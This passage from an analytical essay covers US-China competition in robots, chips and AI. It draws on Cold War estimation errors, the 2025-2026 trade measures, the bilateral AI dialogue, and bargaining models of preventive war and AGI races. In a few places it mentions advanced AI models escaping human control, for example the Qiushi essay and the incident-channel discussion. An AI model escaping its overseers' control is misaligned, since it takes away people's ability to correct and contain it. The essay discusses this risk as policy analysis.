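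Total output also hid waste. According to *The CIA Vindicated* in The National Interest, Henry Rowen, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the early 1980s, urged analysts to pay more attention to shortages and to shoddy goods that counted as output even though nobody bought them.

The Kennedy administration responded to the alarm with modest measures to stimulate the American economy. The economy grew by 5.7 percent a year over the next four years, twice the rate of Eisenhower's second term. When the CIA found that Soviet output had grown by only 2.5 percent in 1963, President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to tell allied governments in Europe. Washington also hoped the news would discourage them from lending to Moscow.

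### Japanese chips and robots

Japan's rise in the 1980s was real and easy to see. Its companies overtook American ones in worldwide chip sales in 1986 and had about half the market by 1988. They also made most of the world's DRAM, the memory chips used in computers. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American weapons might come to depend on foreign chips. Some writers expected Japan's economy to overtake America's by about 2000.

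Japan's last major DRAM maker went bankrupt in 2012, and by 2019 the country's share of chip sales had fallen to about 10 percent. People had mistaken a lead in memory chips for a lead in computing. South Korean firms took over the memory business, and much of the later growth came from processors, chip design and software, where American companies were stronger.

Robot counts also caused confusion. In the early 1980s Japan had roughly 14,000 programmable robots and the United States roughly 4,000. Japan's own count was several times higher because it included simple machines that repeated a fixed sequence or that people controlled by hand. Japan led even without those machines, and its lead grew. By the late 1990s Japan had around 400,000 industrial robots and the United States around 80,000, although the Japanese count still included some simpler machines.

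That was a ratio of five to one, about the same as China's lead over the United States in 2024. Japan's economy stagnated anyway. Its GDP peaked at about 70 percent of America's in 1995 and is now about 14 percent. Exchange rates exaggerated the rise and the fall. The yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which by itself roughly doubled the dollar value of Japanese output.

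The United States responded with trade pressure and subsidies. A 1986 agreement committed Japan to stop selling chips below cost, and Washington pressed for foreign companies to get 20 percent of the Japanese market. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. The government also put about $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. American companies recovered, but it is hard to tell how much these policies helped, because the market was already moving towards products that those companies made well.

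### Missing a real lead

Analysts can also fail to notice a rival's progress. According to David (2020), the United States missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the 1950s, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. That may overstate the failure, because a U-2 photographed the ICBM test site three weeks before Moscow announced a successful test. Still, the shock of 1957 helps explain the inflated estimates that followed.

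The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 caused a similar surprise. JPMorganChase argues that it revealed how much progress had taken place out of sight more than it changed the competition. Many people had relied on comparisons of computing power, which missed how efficiently Chinese engineers were using the chips they had. Satellite photographs of a new factory or power station also can't show how good its software is.

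Official statistics can miss a lead even when nobody is hiding it. Falling prices make physical production look smaller than it is, and statisticians struggle to correct for this when products are new or change quickly.

Governments may not be comparing the two countries' technology at all. SCSP complains that American intelligence agencies assess China's technology but have no mandate to compare it with America's. The CIA didn't compare American and Soviet missile forces in the 1950s either, which left politicians and journalists to do it. SCSP makes such comparisons itself, but warns that Chinese data may be missing or wrong and that its scores depend partly on expert judgement.

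### Signs that would have to move together

Under SCSP's scoring method, a country holds a "truly dominant position" in a technology only if it leads in all five categories. SCSP calls China's lead in robotics decisive, but China doesn't meet that standard because SCSP puts the United States narrowly ahead in innovation.

A decisive lead in production would need stronger evidence still. I would want to see all of these signs together:

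- The leader's robot stock doubles in less than two years, each doubling is faster than the last, and its total physical output grows at least 17 percent a year faster than the rival's.
- Human hours per robot are falling quickly throughout the supply chain.
- The rival reaches the same cost and reliability at least two doublings later, which would leave it with a quarter of the leader's output if they had started level.
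- The leader can keep its factories running without the rival's parts.
- Ordinary factories have switched to making advanced weapons within months.

Neither the United States nor China passes this test today, and none of the three Cold War alarms would have passed it. Fear of a missile gap was based on successful Soviet missile tests, with almost no evidence of production. Soviet output was growing, but productivity growth slowed within a few years. Japan had more robots and sold more chips than the United States, but it was still behind in other kinds of computing and relied on American forces for its defence.

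Even a country that met all five conditions would not have a decisive lead in Bostrom's sense unless it could also find or stop nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons.

This test is deliberately strict, and a government that waited for every sign would probably act too late. If costs fell, reliability improved and unsubsidised orders surged, and all three trends lasted about a year, that would be reason enough to start counting more carefully and to stockpile parts. Both steps would be worth their cost even if no decisive gap opened.

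## How have Washington and Beijing reacted to each other so far?

Since autumn 2025 the United States and China have restricted trade in chips, robots, drones and rare earths. They have still kept buying from each other, and their presidents met three times between May and November 2026. The two governments called only some of these restrictions retaliation. The measures that matter most for robots and AI often came soon after a move by the other side, but the government that imposed them gave other reasons.

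| Date | Measure | Declared retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | US extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies | No |
| October 9, 2025 | China widens its controls on rare earths | No |
| October 10, 2025 | US threatens an extra 100 percent tariff | Yes, for the rare-earth controls |
| June 22, 2026 | China restricts dealings with 56 American companies | Yes, for a US list of "Chinese military companies" |
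| July 28, 2026 | US bars new models of foreign-made mobile robots | No |
| August 5, 2026 | China tightens drone exports, among other steps | Yes, for the robot ban and several other US measures |
| November 19, 2026 | US restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | No |
| November 30, 2026 | China announces export licences for certain legged robots | No |

### Rare earths and the truce

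The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them, to stop the listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The change probably affected thousands of Chinese firms that BIS had never named.

Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced wider controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The ministry gave national security as its reason. It soon complained about a series of new American restrictions, including the subsidiary rule, but didn't present the controls as a reply to them. Officials had probably been drafting rules this complicated for longer than ten days, so the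 American rule may have influenced the timing more than the content. The day after the ministry's announcement, President Donald Trump threatened the extra tariff and named the rare-earth controls as the reason.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China suspended its October controls for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused the subsidiary rule until November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension.

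The White House was too optimistic in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), which said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed a new Chinese promise to address both shortages of rare earths and other minerals and limits on the sale of equipment for processing them. Washington would not have needed that promise if China had removed its controls.

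The United States also relaxed one of its own restrictions in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading AI chip. BIS would instead judge each application separately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China is accepting less computing power for now to reduce its future dependence on the United States.

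### The summer of 2026

Both governments have added companies to their blacklists despite the truce. In June the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to 10 American firms, and the finance ministry barred government purchases of products made by 46 others. MOFCOM (2026) said both steps were a response to Washington's decision to add Chinese businesses to its list of "Chinese military companies", and it described all the American targets as "military-related".

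The next American measure applied directly to robots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most devices that use radio before they can be sold in the United States. On July 28 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which bars new models from approval. The FCC (2026) defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds (four-legged robots). According to the law firm Fenwick, the definition also includes autonomous mobile robots, a category that covers many warehouse carriers. It does not include a welding arm bolted to a factory floor, so the ban leaves out most of the machines in the International Federation of Robotics' count.

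The ban applies to robots made in any foreign country, including humanoids from Japanese companies and from American companies that build them abroad. Manufacturers can ask the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, for an exemption. DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) explains that models the FCC had already approved can still be legally imported, sold and used.

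The FCC acted on the findings of security agencies convened by the White House. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the FCC's official notice, quotes those findings. The agencies gave two main reasons for the ban. Dependence on foreign robots could leave the United States without supplies, and a networked robot could spy on Americans or fall under a hostile operator's control. The agencies did not describe the ban as a response to any particular Chinese action. The FCC had already listed foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign routers in March 2026. It listed power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, on the same day as the robots.

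MOFCOM (2026) replied that the measure only looked non-discriminatory and was really aimed at Chinese companies. The ministry has a point, since China ships at least three quarters of the world's humanoids. But the ban also hurts the United States. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) notes that American developers rely heavily on Chinese-made robots to develop and test their software. These developers can keep using approved models, so the harm will be small at first and grow as those models become outdated.

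China retaliated on August 5. MOFCOM cited both the FCC's measures and the American decision on July 31 to add more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour blacklist, which came one day after the two countries' trade negotiators had spoken by video. The ministry tightened export controls on drones, drone parts and related technology going to the United States. China also suspended follow-up factory inspections by certain American certifiers, opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and sanctioned a testing company that had worked with the FCC. It barred six more American organisations from doing business with Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reports that these included the biotechnology company Applied DNA Sciences and the campaign group Human Rights in China, and that officials would review drone exports case by case.

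The ministry called this response "restrained", which seems fair, since China didn't cut off rare earths or stop selling robots. The drone controls could still hurt the United States, because it wants its own companies to replace the drones it no longer lets in, and those companies may need Chinese motors and batteries.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced American chip can rent time on one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the company Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. BIS (2026) says the rule that took effect on November 19 was meant to close this loophole.

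Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its parent company has its headquarters in China, and the rule applies the same test to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. This is a low limit, since companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Data centres can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked sites, and those that already exceed it have 90 days to get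 a licence.

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS considers those countries likely routes for diversion to China. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are mostly exempt, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore usually keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

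The new rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including controls on exporting the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The repeal changes little in practice because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027 and could still revise it.

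American politics explains this rule better than anything China did that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid allegations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom press reports describe as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The allegations are unproven, but PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reported that they had stirred debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep its chips from China. Bessent said the Treasury had been pressing the Commerce Department for months to act, so the scandal probably sped up the rule but did not originally cause it. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end.

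### China's robot licences

On November 30 China announced that exporters of certain legged robots would need licences from December 29. The official explanation in Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) does not mention any American measure, although the timing could suggest retaliation. The announcement came four months after the American robot ban and 11 days after the chip rule took effect. A ministry spokesperson said the items had military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that China had notified several trading partners beforehand. In August the same ministry had listed the American actions it was responding to, so the omission this time is some evidence that it had other motives, or at least wanted to keep the dispute from growing.

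The controls are narrower than an embargo. According to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026), a legged or wheel-legged robot needs a licence only if it passes thresholds for features such as weight, speed, range and the ability to cross obstacles. One- and two-legged machines are exempt from this hardware category unless someone could combine them into a controlled type, so many humanoids should fall outside it. Robot dogs, which China's army has used in exercises, will probably be the most affected.

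The rules for parts and software are broader, covering certain high-torque joints for controlled robots and software designed for legged robots of all types, including operating systems, simulators and systems for collecting training data. They also cover technologies for dexterous hands, navigation and coordinating several robots. The American ban already keeps new Chinese models out of the United States, so the licences matter more for American robot makers that want Chinese components and for customers in other countries. Their effect will depend on how many applications the ministry approves.

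### Industrial policy

China pays for robots and also finds uses for them. In October 2025, the Communist Party's leaders named embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, as one of the new industries to develop under the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. In January 2026, eight government departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that calls for test lines and training grounds.

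The national drive that China began in June 2026 gives state-owned companies and provincial governments much of the work of turning prototypes into useful products. They have to provide real workplaces, bring robot makers and users together, and measure whether the machines improve productivity and safety. By the end of the year, according to Cheung, the government wants to identify more than 100 valuable applications and have the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids, though its minimum target for humanoids actually in commercial use was only 10,000.

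Cheung cites a Reuters finding that Chinese authorities had directed more than $20 billion towards humanoids and related technologies. Government purchases of humanoids and associated systems rose 45-fold, from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024, but the larger sum would buy fewer than 1,200 of EngineAI's basic humanoids. The state had spent far more on helping companies build robots than on buying them, which helps explain why it then turned to finding customers. Officials also have an economic reason to promote robots, since China's workforce is shrinking and its factories face competition from cheaper producers in India and Southeast Asia.

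The United States has relied more on private investment and, since July, on keeping foreign robots out. Cheung wants the White House to adopt a national robotics strategy and federal agencies to be early buyers of robots for dangerous jobs such as handling hazardous materials. Members of Congress have proposed a National Commission on Robotics Act. The commission would study the industry and recommend policies, so new programmes would probably be years away even if the act passed.

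In 2025 the Pentagon invested in the mining company MP Materials, guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years and promised to buy its rare-earth magnets. Washington has no comparable programme for robots. The import ban protects American robot makers from Chinese competition at home, but they still have to find customers willing to reorganise their factories around unproven machines.

### From trade talks to talks about AI

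The Beijing summit in May was mostly about trade. Xi proposed a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House accepted similar wording. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* treats the phrase as Xi's main offer. China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. The two governments also set up a Board of Trade for goods that neither considers sensitive, and a Board of Investment. The White House's summary of the summit didn't mention AI.

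Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held a first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States. It was the first within the trade negotiations, but the Biden administration had already held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. A few days after the September dialogue, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to make it permanent and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

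The two governments' announcements are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". So the American name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

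Both governments described the meeting planned for November as the next exchange. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it the "next round", which fits with the September session having been the first. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting had not yet taken place on November 17, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. It is also unclear how serious an incident would have to be to trigger a warning. A company whose model escaped its controls might not tell its own government promptly, and until it did, that government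 couldn't warn the other.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the two leaders' summit as producing no major breakthroughs, and the channel may have been its most useful result. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. However, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

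The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In one account he said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in another he limited the requirement to launching a "major military operation", which would allow drones to choose individual targets once a war had begun. An officer who spent a few seconds approving a long list of targets might satisfy both versions. The new understanding covers much more than the one Xi and President Joe Biden reached in November 2024, but it is less precise than their agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

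### Is it one race?

Chinese officials describe AI mainly as a technology to develop and share, and present American restrictions as the problem. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. After the September summit, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Chinese officials viewed the talks positively. This position suits China because it trails in advanced chips and would benefit from easier access to them, but it is harder to reconcile with China's own controls on rare earths, drones and robots.

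Some Chinese writers are much more worried about the technology itself. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. One essay doesn't establish government policy, but the party uses Qiushi to tell its officials how to think, so the leadership was evidently willing to let them read this warning.

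American leaders usually talk about a single race to build the best AI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS doubts that China is pursuing the same goal. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports him, since China's most visible programme puts existing AI into workplaces. But China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies' models are only months behind the best American ones. The two countries seem to be competing in several fields at once and to prioritise them differently.

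How well each country's restrictions work depends partly on the other's goals. American chip controls do the most damage to a country that wants to train the largest models. They may do less to one that wants adequate AI in millions of machines, although running that many machines could also take a lot of computing power. China's controls on robot parts would matter little to a country that cared only about software. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, but also that the United States wants to "de-risk" its trade with China, not end it.

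### How far this resembles a Cold War

Technology denial fits the Cold War comparison best. Both governments now restrict dual-use goods because of what the other might do with them, and the American controls on AI chips resemble the Western embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc. But the United States agreed on that embargo with its allies, whereas in 2026 it acted alone. Its measures also hit allies, which suggests that it was not trying to build a bloc. The robot ban shuts out new models from Japan and Germany, and the chip rule requires licences for chips going to Thailand, an American treaty ally.

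Neither country has tried to block most technology sales, which Davidson thinks a country would have to do to outgrow the rest of the world. American companies can sell H200 chips to China with a licence, and Chinese companies can still export robots. In November the two governments were discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other.

The relationship between the United States and China in 2026 is closer to the Soviet-American relationship of the early 1970s than to that of the 1950s. In the early 1970s the superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear weapons and the United States sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain, but the technology embargo stayed in place. Even then, the two countries traded far less than the United States and China do now. Turpin's definition of a cold war requires hostility across all domains, so 2026 looks like a partial case at most.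 Buzan's definition depends on whether leaders think their differences are worth fighting about, which can't be judged from export licences and aircraft orders.

Relations could still worsen quickly. In autumn 2025, the threat of a 100 percent tariff came 11 days after the subsidiary rule. In late November 2026, the future of the tariff truce still depended on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for mid-December in Miami.

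## Why might a widening lead cause a crisis or a war?

A country that expects to become much weaker than its rival may decide to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this preventive war. It can happen even if both governments would rather have peace and know exactly how strong the other is, because the rising country can't prove that it will hold back once it is stronger. Nuclear weapons make an all-out preventive war between the United States and China very unlikely, but they do less to prevent limited attacks or a crisis that escalates.

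### Why promises fail

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is almost always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $20 billion. Each expects to gain $30 billion by fighting, but would get $50 billion by splitting the territory evenly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that one reason governments sometimes fail to reach such deals is that they hide or exaggerate their strength when they bargain. Another is the commitment problem, which arises because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

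No court can make a great power keep its promises. Once the rising state is stronger, it will ask for more, and the weaker state will have to agree. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

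Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far enough and fast enough. Even if the rising state offers everything it has today, that may not make up for what the other side is about to lose.

A rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack. An AI leader could do something similar by selling its rival chips or access to its models, whereas strict export controls withhold them.

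### A worked example

Suppose two countries disagree over something worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining country's chance of winning a war now is p, and if it waits, that chance falls by s. War costs it c per period, measured as a share of the stake. The second period counts d times as much as the first, so a high d represents a short present followed by a long future. The declining country gains from war now if

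(p − c)(1 + d) > 1 + d · max(0, p − s − c)

The left side is what the declining country expects to get from fighting now. The right side is the best peace the rising country can credibly offer, which is the whole stake in the first period and then only as much as the declining country could get by fighting in the second. If the declining country would lose more than it gained by fighting in the second period, it would give in and get nothing, so the second-period amount can't fall below zero.

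With p = 0.5, s = 0.3 and d = 5, the choice depends on the cost of war.

| Cost of war (c) | War now | Best credible peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 | War |
| 0.4 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 1 + 5 × 0 = 1 | Peace |

War is no longer worthwhile once c reaches one third. In the first row, both countries would be better off sharing the stake equally in both periods. Each would get 3, compared with 2.4 from war if both have the same costs. But after the shift the rising country could take 0.9 of the stake, so nobody would believe its promise to take only 0.5.

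Leaders' beliefs about the stake matter as much as the weapons. Suppose a war would cost a country $4 trillion per period. If its leaders think the dispute is worth $10 trillion, c, the cost of war as a share of the stake, is 0.4 and they keep the peace. If only their beliefs change, and they become convinced that their rival is about to dominate the world, they might put the stake at $40 trillion. Then c falls to 0.1 and war looks worthwhile.

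*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, a rational rival that knew this would have a strong reason to strike first.

A temporary lead is much less dangerous than a permanent one. If d is 1 instead of 5, and c is 0.1, the declining country gets 0.8 from war and at least 1 from peace, however far its chances of winning fall. A government that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to risk a war.

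### China behind in AI, the United States behind in production

Chinese leaders might expect American AI to ruin their chances in a conflict over Taiwan within a couple of years. An American promise not to exploit such a lead would be hard to believe, if only because the next president could drop it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

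China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and then put it to better use. RAND's Karl Mueller suggests this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Attacking American laboratories would undermine that plan, and spying on them would make much more sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. China's emphasis in 2026 on putting existing AI to work fits this reading, but it could change if the American lead grew from months to years.

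If China's lead in production kept growing, American leaders might want to use their advantages in AI and chips while those still mattered. A confrontation over Taiwan could look better to them in 2028 than in 2038. But the United States also has a reason to wait until about 2030, because it will take that long to replace the many advanced missiles it used in the war with Iran. That shortage gives China a reason to act sooner, although it also has a reason to wait because its industrial strength is growing.

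The theory predicts that a rising state will be patient, since its position improves with time. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War although they were weak and rising. A Chinese lead in production therefore wouldn't guarantee Chinese restraint.

The danger would be greatest if both governments thought they were losing. Washington could focus on China's lead in factories and Beijing on the American lead in AI, and each could conclude that it had better act soon. If each focused on its own lead instead, both would be happy to wait.

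Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war would be cheaper than paying forever. If the United States had to spend more and more to keep up with Chinese factories, it might reason this way about a conventional war, but hardly about a nuclear one.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

By Powell's reasoning, a slow industrial shift should be less dangerous than a sudden AI breakthrough. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both countries care a great deal about the future. Powell's condition for preventive war is then met if the declining country's chance of winning falls by more than 25 percentage points at once (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). A sudden 30-point fall would meet this condition, but the same fall spread evenly over ten years would not, because the two governments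 could adjust their bargain a little each year.

*Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that extends this kind of model to shifts lasting many periods, finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war. German leaders had watched Russia grow stronger for years before going to war in 1914. A government that sees a trend early has time to negotiate, but it can also use that time to plan an attack.

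An AI lead is a more tempting target than a robotics lead, because an attacker might hope to set back an AI project by hitting a few data centres or killing a few researchers, whereas destroying China's two million industrial robots would require an enormous war. But the losing side may have more time than it thinks. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through a major economy and its armed forces, so the first country to build it would not immediately become unbeatable.

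### When nobody knows who is ahead

Uncertainty can cause a war even when neither side is declining. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about the two armies but couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have revealed Japan's plan.

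AI makes this problem worse. A government that proved it could shut down its rival's air defences would also show the rival what to repair.

In her paper for the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps concludes that faster progress could make the world safer. She argues that the greatest danger is the long period before AGI in which governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker transition would shorten that period. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, especially if both countries tested their plans in simulations with shared rules.

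Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of computing projects, and she admits that a country which reveals its progress while its rival hides could lose out. The missile gap partly supports her, since better information showed that American fears were exaggerated. But that information came from satellites, and building missiles faster would not have supplied it.

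Clear information also wouldn't solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's account, preventive war happens when both sides agree about who is rising. If AGI made Chinese leaders certain that they were about to fall permanently behind, it could remove the uncertainty that had been holding them back. In Powell's view, something like this happened in 1939, when Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims.

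Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. The *AI 2027* team's more recent forecasts are much closer to Brundage's, and such a timeline would leave less time to build the institutions Kreps wants.

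Brundage says companies already cut corners to keep up with each other. They used to hold back some models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He fears that armed forces will do the same. One possible result is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that people can't stop the fighting before it does great harm. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop hotlines and ideas about deterrence, but an AI lead could change hands within weeks.

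Kreps is right that a long period of secrecy is dangerous, but Brundage has the better argument about speed. A race gives both sides more reason to hide what they have, so it is unlikely to bring the openness that Kreps's case depends on.

### The race as a game

Game theorists describe a race with a table of what each side gets from each pair of choices. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit, A, and the second gets a smaller benefit, B, by adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled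 AI or new weapons of mass destruction.

If a country accelerates while its rival stays cautious, its expected benefit rises by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The type of game depends on whether this increase is larger or smaller than c. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the increase is 2. The tables give the American result first and the Chinese second.

**Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1)**

| | China: normal pace | China: accelerate |
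|---|---|---|
| United States: normal pace | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States: accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Here each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. So both accelerate and each gets 5, although each would have got 6 if both had kept to the normal pace.

**Assurance game (c = 3)**

| | China: normal pace | China: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| United States: normal pace | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
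| United States: accelerate | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

When the shared danger is greater, neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back. But each still wants to accelerate if the other accelerates, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will too.

Fearon thought two states in this kind of situation could easily solve their problem by talking, though he was writing about the decision to attack. Abraham and colleagues think the states would also need ways to check on each other. That seems right for AI, because a training run is easier to hide than an army preparing to attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement in June 2026, and the dialogue that began in September has not yet produced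 one.

The model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm c, so the other might as well accelerate too, even if that harm is human extinction. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country could have good reason to hold back even when the other accelerates. In the second table, it would do so if a second racer raised the harm to each country by more than 2.

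Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. Cooperation can then last if it offers higher payoffs in the meantime and each side threatens to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Cooperation gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches. In one version of the model, using the numbers from the first table and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in each round, cooperation lasts only if each country's payoff per round is at least 0.11 higher than it would be from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the required difference rises to 1, about nine times as much. Even the smaller difference may be unrealistic, since the company with the better model usually earns more before AGI arrives.

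*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches more pessimistic conclusions. Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible when Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether repetition helps, so neither result is a general law about AI races.

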